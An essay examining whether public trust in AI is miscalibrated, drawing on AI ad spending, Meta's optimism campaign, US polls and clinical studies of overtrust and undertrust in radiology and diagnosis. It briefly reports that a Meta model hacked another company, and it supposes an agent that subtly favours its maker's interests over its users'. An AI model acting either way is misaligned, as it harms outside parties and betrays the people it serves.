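Most of Build American AI's published plans concern laws and infrastructure. It first planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, largely to promote federal regulation of AI in place of separate state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It later started a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with about $50 million in cash available, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

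Someone can support these policies without trusting the products. A business owner might want a single federal law because complying with 50 state laws is expensive, but still believe that chatbots give terrible medical advice. Conversely, someone who relies on a chatbot every day might oppose a data centre near their home.

Policy advertisements should therefore be judged on whether their claims about jobs, electricity prices or China are true. It would be unfair to criticise them merely because their message would be the same if chatbots were less accurate. This also applies to the television ads about data centre jobs on which Meta spent $6 million. The accuracy test becomes relevant when someone uses a product's supposed benefits to support a policy, as Linke did by recommending AI for family organisation and appealing for it to be built in America.

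### Television advertising

The largest AI companies spend far more on advertising than Build American AI. The measurement firm iSpot estimated these companies' spending on conventional US television ads for AI, and Marketing Brew published the estimates.

| Company | All of 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
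| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |
| Total | $399.3 million | $266.3 million |

In less than four months, the five companies spent two-thirds of their total for the previous year. The comparison exaggerates the growth because the 2026 period includes the Super Bowl, where a 30-second slot cost about $8 million. Still, advertising grew in other media. Sensor Tower put AI brands' US ad spending at $424 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. It also found that spending on health and wellness ads that mention AI rose 165% in the year to May.

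Much of the companies' television spending, which Greene calls an "ad blitz to build trust", is on ordinary product advertising. Google's Super Bowl ad showed a mother and son using its Gemini model to picture their new home. Viewers can learn from an ad like this what a product is for, which may be useful to those who have never tried it. But they learn almost nothing about how often the product makes mistakes, because Google could have run the same ad for a worse model.

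Heavy advertising may be a sign that a product has no faults that customers would notice, such as an ugly picture of a living room, since a company wastes its money if customers try the product and leave disappointed. This reasoning doesn't apply to faults that customers don't notice. Heavy advertising also doesn't guarantee trust. Marketing Brew reported that consumers reacted in a "sharply negative" way to the AI ads at the Super Bowl.

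### Meta's optimism campaign

In July 2026, Meta launched a paid campaign with a video ad that presented the company as optimistic about AI and some of its competitors as promoters of fear. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) quotes the campaign's promise that "while technology will change, our intention behind it never will." Meta is asking people to trust its purposes, but viewers cannot check the claim from the ad.

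Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, followed it on 10 August with an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Much of it is about policy. Zuckerberg wants companies to distribute superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) to everyone, and warns that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign competitors. He also makes promises about products, including a personal agent that will work around the clock on its owner's health, career and finances, but gives no error rates for any Meta product.

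Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Zuckerberg discusses AI and cybersecurity in several places without mentioning the incident. Readers can rarely see what a company would have said if its products had behaved worse, but here they had recent evidence of a Meta model behaving badly, and the reassurance didn't address it. However, one incident doesn't show how reliable Meta's products are in general, and Zuckerberg may have written most of the essay before it happened.

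Part of the essay goes beyond reassurance. Zuckerberg says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. If the directors use that power well, Meta will deserve more trust. Outsiders could better judge whether they do if the board published its reviews, including any that delayed a release.

Zuckerberg also argues that people won't adopt personal agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" them, Meta and others will have solved alignment, the problem of making AI serve people's goals. But people do use systems they distrust. Morning Consult's president, Kyle Dropp, said of a May 2026 survey that "trust hasn’t caught up to usage" (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Billions of users also might not notice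 if an agent subtly favoured its maker's interests.

### When raising trust improves calibration

Some campaigns are right to raise trust. Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool that detects 90 of every 100 breast cancers, while its doctors working alone detect 80. Many local patients believe the tool misses half of all cancers and refuse to let the clinic use it on their scans. The clinic runs a campaign that gives the correct detection rate, the name of the independent group that measured it, and the rate of false alarms. Patients trust the tool more, their beliefs become more accurate, and the clinic finds some cancers earlier. The campaign also passes the test, because the clinic would have published a different figure or run no campaign if the tool had performed worse.

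The clinic isn't at fault for wanting to raise trust. Advocates can fairly add that saying nothing also harms patients, and that patients who ignore a table of error rates might listen to someone whose cancer the tool found. Even a selected story can bring trust closer to the right level in a patient who is too frightened of the tool. But the same story also reaches patients who already think the tool never makes mistakes, and it makes their overtrust worse. Adding the detection rate to the story would help both groups.

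Suppose a software update a year later reduces the tool's detection rate to 70 in every 100, below the doctors' rate. A clinic that only wanted more trust could keep showing the original patient's story, which would still be true, but one that wanted calibrated trust would have to publish the new figure and tell patients to trust the tool less.

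## The argument that the public trusts AI too little

The clinic in the last example could tell that its patients trusted a good tool too little, because it knew both what they believed and how the tool performed. Many governments, companies and think tanks believe that the public as a whole has the same problem. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) contains a one-sentence version of their view: "Boosting trust is essential to encouraging and enabling AI adoption." The argument has three premises:

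1. The public has little trust in AI.
2. Low trust holds back use.
3. More use would do good.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that governments and companies should raise trust.

### The case for raising trust

The UK government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. It cites an OECD estimate that adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the UK's economic output by 2030. The government warns that foreign competitors may capture those gains if British industries move slowly. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, writes that people will adopt AI widely only if they are confident it is safe.

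Canada's government called trust the "north star" of its national AI strategy and described low trust and low AI literacy as "the binding constraints" on deeper use, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*.

Another argument concerns fairness. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, warns that a lack of trust will leave disadvantaged groups behind, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*. People who refuse a useful tool may never find out what they missed, while more confident people gain an advantage. A council may also abandon a good tool because most residents object, which deprives the residents who trust it. Companies and their investors have a commercial argument for more trust, because people are less likely to buy a product they distrust. Zuckerberg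 relied on the same idea in his essay when he wrote that people won't adopt personal agents they don't trust.

Many of these advocates want AI to deserve the extra trust. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists what trust requires: modern privacy and online safety laws, national expertise in AI safety, and secure government systems. The UK is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement to develop ways of checking AI systems. Its findings could give people good reasons to trust AI more, but they would sometimes show that a popular product is unreliable. Trust in that product should then fall, and its use probably should too. That could conflict with the UK government's aim of having the fastest AI adoption in the G7.

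### What the polls measure

Polls leave little doubt that Americans have a low opinion of AI. Roser (2026) compared recent random-sample surveys from five pollsters in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The table combines some of Roser's figures with results from two reports by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation: *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

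| Pollster and dates in 2026 | US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 16% positive, 40% negative |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or none |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or none |
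| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more good or more harm | 34% more good, 55% more harm |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% more excited than concerned, 52% more concerned than excited |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 2% extremely good, 17% extremely bad |

Question wording affects the size of the gap. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's June survey. Gallup also offered a middle answer in its May survey of 3,270 adults, and only 9% gave a positive answer.

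Most Britons also have negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Americans aged 18 to 34 expressed distrust in a CNBC and Generation Lab survey mentioned in Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026). Americans are unusually worried by international standards. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

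However, the questions in the table are about AI's effects on society and daily life, or about the companies and officials in charge of it, not about whether AI systems give correct answers. A translator might dread a chatbot because she thinks it translates almost perfectly. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. AI would threaten fewer jobs if it were bad at the work, so this fear may reflect a high opinion of its abilities. The same may be true of the 73% who told Quinnipiac in September that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

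Commentators often treat concern about AI as distrust of it. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, and Tangermann concludes that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it." But Pew's question doesn't mention trust. McClain and Park's yearly figures also show that almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, from 38% to 52%. Concern has barely changed since then, although people have seen much more of AI.

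A general question about AI also lumps very different systems together, as the Morning Consult poll did. Gottfried and colleagues asked people what kind of AI first came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Someone thinking of ChatGPT and someone thinking of *The Terminator* are judging different things. People's views also depend on what the AI is used for. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that respondents were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

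Party politics affects some of the answers. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. Distrust of companies also fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, which left the overall figure at 59% in both years. Changes in AI's reliability cannot explain these opposite shifts, because they did not differ by party.

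International rankings don't show undertrust either. According to Global Government Forum, the Canadian government defends its strategy by citing a study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which ranked Canada 42nd for trust in AI. A country near the bottom could still trust AI about the right amount if the countries above it trust AI too much. The study also ranked Canada 44th for AI training and literacy. That gives the government a good reason to teach people how to use AI, but some of them may learn that they had trusted it too much.

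A better argument for undertrust is that people who know more about AI expect more good from it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* describes surveys in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports another large gap, 84% to 44%, for medical care. Experts may well know things about AI's abilities that the public has missed. But many also earn their living from AI, or chose to work on it because they expected good things from it. Their knowledge of the technology doesn't make them experts on who will lose a job, and nobody can yet check a 20-year forecast.

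The first premise is therefore true of public views about AI companies and AI's effects on society. But the argument depends on trust being *too* low, which these polls can't establish. The same person could trust a translation tool too little, trust a chatbot's legal advice too much, and be right to doubt the company behind both.

### Low trust and rising use

Chatbot use has grown quickly in the United States, which would be unexpected if low trust strongly held back use. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that 33% of US adults had used a chatbot by August 2024 and that 51% used one in June 2026. The real growth may have been even larger, because the earlier survey asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot and so counted those who had tried one and given up. Over roughly the same period, concern about AI and distrust of AI companies hardly changed.

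Differences between age groups also suggest that worry and use are only weakly related. Among Americans over 65, 59% are more concerned than excited about AI and 23% use chatbots. Among those under 30, 55% are more concerned than excited, but 66% use chatbots. Only 39% of the under-30s were more concerned than excited in 2024, so their worry has grown while they have been using AI heavily.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) explains that people may use a technology because it is convenient, because their employer requires it or because they have no alternative. An office worker who dislikes a chatbot can still use it to finish a report, and may check every sentence or none. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is bad for society but copies its answers unchecked is overtrusting those answers, and a campaign to raise trust could make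 this worse.

Still, some evidence suggests that use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more. In a British survey by the Tony Blair Institute and the polling firm Ipsos, lack of trust was the biggest reason for not using generative AI, according to The Digital Insider's *Public trust deficit is a major hurdle for AI growth* (2025). Lai and colleagues surveyed 934 people in China and found that those who used AI more often, and for more purposes, trusted it more. Stanford HAI reports a similar pattern between countries. India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust in AI and its use at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both.

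These correlations don't show which came first. People may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it by using it. In the second case, raising trust first might achieve little. Countries also differ in many other ways that affect how people work.

Distrust of the answers is only the third most common reason Americans give for not using chatbots. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons.

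| Reason for not using chatbots | Share of non-users who call it a major reason |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% |
| Don't trust chatbots to give accurate information | 45% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% |

The third reason, doubt about accuracy, is one of the few poll results that concern trust in an output. Since non-users were 51% of adults, about 23% of all American adults avoid chatbots at least partly for this reason. Many of them also gave other reasons, so trusting the accuracy of chatbots more might not make them start using them. Two-thirds of all non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year.

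The second reason is also a kind of distrust, in this case of whoever receives the information. A company could respond by collecting less information or by accepting legal limits on how it uses what it collects.

According to the UK government's own research, practical problems are the main barriers to businesses adopting AI. 71% of firms cited a lack of identified uses, which more trust in AI would not solve, and 60% cited a lack of skills. The government lists ethical concerns later, alongside high costs and unclear regulation.

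The second premise is partly true. Distrust keeps some people from using AI, but it has not prevented rapid growth in AI use in the United States, and it is not the main obstacle for many people and firms. Low trust may matter more for public services, where people can object to a tool on behalf of everyone.

### What unused benefit would look like

In Pew's February survey, 61% of American chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. But people tend to keep using tools that suit them, so those who avoid chatbots may have less to gain, especially the majority who say they aren't interested. People can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them, particularly if its mistakes surface later.

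To show that distrust is wasting a benefit, an advocate would have to know how well people manage without the tool:

unused benefit = people kept away by distrust × (success rate with the tool − success rate without it)

Suppose a tool completes 90% of tax forms correctly, while people working alone get 80% right. If 400 people do their own forms because they distrust the tool, they get 320 right instead of 360. Now suppose another 400 people, who report the same level of distrust in a poll, have accountants who get 95% right. Persuading them to switch to the tool would cut the number of correct forms from 380 to 360.

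A trial could show which group a campaign is dealing with. Researchers would recruit people who refuse the tool, tell a random half of them how accurate it is and who measured this, and count the correct forms in each half. If the informed people used the tool more and got more forms right, their trust had been too low. If they used it more and got fewer right, the campaign would have increased adoption but done harm. Use would rise in both cases, so the number of users alone would not show whether the campaign had helped.

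The British innovation charity Nesta asked members of the public to discuss and review Magic Notes, an AI tool for social care. Afterwards, 74% thought that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). This is more informative than a poll about AI in general, because the participants judged a tool with a specific job. But their approval depended on what they learned about the tool, and it doesn't show that social care improved. Nesta also recommended monitoring the tool's effects on waiting times and on the experience of the people it serves. Good results on those measures would show that people who rejected the tool were missing a real benefit.

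The OECD's estimate of the gains to Britain is much less direct evidence, because it projects what adoption could do for the economy. The UK government itself says the real gains will come from "deep adoption", in which firms redesign how they work, and not just from using AI to draft emails. Persuading millions of people to feel better about chatbots could therefore raise trust and use without producing much of the £55 billion.

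More use of AI can also harm people other than the user. An employer may save money with an accurate tool that puts several people out of work. The tool's accuracy gives those people no reason to welcome it, and neither does the national gain unless they share in it. The public's worries about jobs and personal data are partly about who will benefit, so evidence that AI works well cannot settle them.

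More use of a tool does good when the tool works better than what people would otherwise do and its use does little harm to others. Many tools probably meet both conditions, but that has to be shown for each one. The general argument for raising trust in AI fails for this reason and because its first premise is weak. A narrower argument still holds for cases like the clinic's, where people avoid a tool because they wrongly think it performs worse than the alternative. Medicine is a good place to look for such cases because researchers can often compare the AI's and the doctor's diagnoses with what the patient actually had.

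## How far clinicians overtrust and undertrust AI

Clinicians both overtrust and undertrust AI. They follow wrong suggestions about images they might have read correctly alone, and they discount correct suggestions that would have improved their diagnoses. Experiments can reveal both errors because researchers control what advice each clinician sees. Most of these experiments measure how much clinicians rely on the advice rather than how much they say they trust it.

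### Wrong suggestions about medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a simulated rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

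| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Overall, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. In the experiment, 30% of the 40 suggestions were wrong, so a radiologist who copied every one would have scored 70%. The inexperienced group scored about 62%. They misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, but they also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

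The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of a real screening tool. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the one tested, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients. If radiologists reacted the same way to a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, the inexperienced group would get 77% right. But they might check a more reliable tool less carefully and miss more of its errors.

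According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard, and the radiologists might have misread them even without an AI suggestion.

In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less often and for less time with the AI. They seem to have searched less because the AI had marked nothing. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong.

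People can also benefit from an AI tool that performs poorly. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, on images of arms and hands. Each participant judged three examinations before and after seeing the AI's output. The AI had done well on its laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. It gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

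When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7. Across all participants, only the gain was statistically significant. Their overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.6% because they corrected more mistakes than they introduced, even though the tool was right only 57% of the time.

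### Wrong advice from language models

A radiologist can inspect the spot that an AI has marked on an image, but a chatbot's wrong diagnosis is harder to check because it may come with a plausible argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically.

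The physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

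The average includes three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may be even larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice, because everyone had access to ChatGPT, or whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

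*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation that measured 223 health professionals' decisions both with and without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without help.

The problem persists with newer models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw cues about the advice's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, so the second group probably accepted some errors they could have caught. Because the errors were planted, the study shows how physicians respond to such mistakes but not how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes them by itself.

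Seeing a model's reasoning does not necessarily help clinicians. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from the model, and that showing its reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

### Radiologists who discount good predictions

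The best evidence of undertrust comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each possible disease. Its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participants, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the participants' performance on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

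The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by less than its accuracy justified. The predictions improved their readings when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure of their own reading also did better with the predictions, while those who were confident did worse.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists treating the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight does not explain the harm, since someone who makes only a little use of good advice should still do better than someone who gets none.

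Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would also multiply them by 4. If the AI responded to the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and the odds should be 4 to 9. If it detected something separate that the radiologist missed, the odds should be 16 to 9. The table shows the probability of pneumonia a radiologist would reach under three ways of treating the AI's prediction.

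| | AI responded to the same shadow | AI detected something separate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 31% | 64% |
| Radiologist ignores the AI | 31% | 31% |
| Radiologist discounts the AI and multiplies by 2 | 47% | 47% |
| Radiologist gives the AI full weight and multiplies by 4 | 64% | 64% |

A radiologist who always discounts the AI estimates 16 points too high in the first case and 17 points too low in the second. The same habit produces both overtrust and undertrust because the radiologist doesn't know which of the two cases applies. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

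### Physicians who do worse than the model they consult

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, also found that physicians gained little from good AI advice. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the physicians' median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

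Undertrust is one possible reason, as the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. But they may also have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure which of these happened.

An August 2026 essay in JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, argues that the problem is general. Medical Economics quotes it as saying that where AI consistently outperforms people, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids." According to the medical information service epocrates, the essay cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. It also reports that people were averse to algorithms in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, most strongly when they were experts.

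GPT-4 is now an old model, and clinicians can lose more by ignoring a newer one. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in Science in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases.

Trials of physicians working with language models still give mixed results. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. The model did not improve diagnostic accuracy but reduced the time per case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a randomised trial, later than Goh's, in which GPT-4 modestly improved performance on patient care tasks. A trial that reports only accuracy cannot show whether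 physicians trusted the model too little, because a physician who ignores correct advice and one who accepts wrong advice can get the same score.

### Ignored alerts

Clinicians override many medication warnings, and Wong and colleagues cite research that links these overrides to a higher risk of prescribing errors. But some alerts deserve little trust, so ignoring an alert is not always undertrust.

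Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right. A doctor who expected most alerts to be false was well calibrated, but dismissing them could still have been a mistake, because a 12% chance of sepsis may justify a quick look at the patient. It would have been more dangerous to assume that patients without an alert were safe.

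### Reliance in a working hospital

Most experiments are too short to show how reliance changes over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read in one hospital system before and after it introduced an AI tool. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When it finds one, it moves the scan to the front of the queue and displays an orange alert.

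In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists could have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they could have stopped checking them properly. Patient death rates stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, though deaths depend on much besides how well a radiologist reads a scan.

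How often radiologists agree with an AI is not enough to tell whether they trust it appropriately. If 12% of its alerts are false, radiologists who reject 12% of the alerts at random agree with the AI as often as those who reject exactly the false ones, but they catch only about one false alert in eight.

The differences between radiologists are better evidence of a problem. Even after five years, some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. They used the same tool, so unless they saw very different patients, some must have relied on it too much or too little.

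The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert, as a rough measure of attention. Radiologists who hovered over 26% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over 8% of alerts and among those who hovered over 45%. The 8% group may have been bypassing the tool and the 45% group checking it closely, so the same level of agreement can reflect opposite habits.

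### Why the same clinicians make both errors

Users' first impressions of a tool depend partly on luck. If the tool is right 90% of the time, about 35% of users will see no errors in their first ten cases, while 10% will see an error in the first case. Those who see no errors may come to trust the tool too much, as the ten correct suggestions in Dratsch's study encouraged the radiologists to do. Those who see an error immediately may give up on it.

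*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing within the expected range. In Rainey's experiment, average trust on a 0-to-5 scale fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers after only three examinations. Lower trust was reasonable for a tool that was right 57% of the time, but nobody had told the participants the right answers, so they were judging the tool partly by whether it agreed with them.

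Time pressure encourages whichever response is quickest, so a busy doctor might accept a chatbot's diagnosis and close a pop-up warning on the same shift. Strong and colleagues found that clinicians over-relied on AI in some studies when they were short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

Some of clinicians' overtrust has little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. An unsure physician may accept a confident answer from any source that seems competent.

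The law gives clinicians reasons to rely on AI too much or too little. Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has reportedly received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Researchers have yet to establish how the risk of liability affects doctors' decisions.

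The most basic cause is that clinicians rarely find out which cases a tool handles badly. They see one patient at a time and often never learn what the patient had. Of the 35,896 patients in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study whose first scan was read with AI, only 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Even a follow-up scan may not show whether the clinician or the AI was right, because treatment can dissolve a clot before then.

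Relying on a tool may also weaken the skill clinicians need to catch its errors. When experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as only an early sign, because the study compared two short periods and other things may have changed between them.

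AI can also improve clinicians' judgement of their own accuracy. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists with AI support were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

### The balance of the evidence

Nobody can yet say whether overtrust or undertrust is more common across medicine. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust. Most of these relied on clinicians' self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only six used a measure of calibration.

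Of the 57 studies, 28 reported higher trust or more willingness to use a system, 11 reported that trust matched the system's competence, and 10 described over-reliance or similar problems. Other studies found that clinicians dismissed alerts or hesitated to adopt a tool. These counts don't measure how common overtrust and undertrust are, because a study can report higher trust without showing that the increase was deserved.

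Of 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits, and 22, including some of those 38, found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

Of the 140 studies, 121 reported positive results for people working with AI. But many measured speed or user acceptance instead of accuracy, and few tracked patient outcomes. Clinicians can also benefit from a tool on average while seriously overtrusting it, because they can gain from its many right answers and still accept most of its wrong ones.

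### What a campaign for more or less trust would do

The case for more trust is strong where a tool has improved care in a large trial. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the standard method, and did 44% less reading. A screening programme that rejected this system out of general distrust might miss about 14 cancers per 10,000 women. The trial did not measure whether earlier detection prevented deaths, but a campaign that persuaded such a programme to adopt the system would probably do good.

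Persuading individual clinicians to defer more often is riskier. In Goh's trial, physicians who adopted GPT-4's answers outright could have scored about 92% instead of 76%. In the Pakistani trial, the same deference would have led more physicians to accept the planted errors. Physicians in both trials had to judge whether a plausible diagnosis was right, and a general message about AI would not have helped them identify the wrong ones.

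In the pneumonia example, too, a campaign that convinced the radiologist to give the AI full weight would bring the radiologist's estimate to the correct 64% if the AI had detected something separate. If the AI had responded to the same shadow as the radiologist, the estimate would rise from 47% to 64%, further above the correct 31%. A campaign that convinced the radiologist to ignore the AI would correct the estimate in the second case but make it less accurate in the first.

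A campaign would also reach people who need opposite advice. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospital system, a message in favour of AI might help a radiologist who rejected half the alerts without looking at them, but it could make a colleague who accepted nearly all of them less likely to check any. A warning about AI errors could have the reverse effects.

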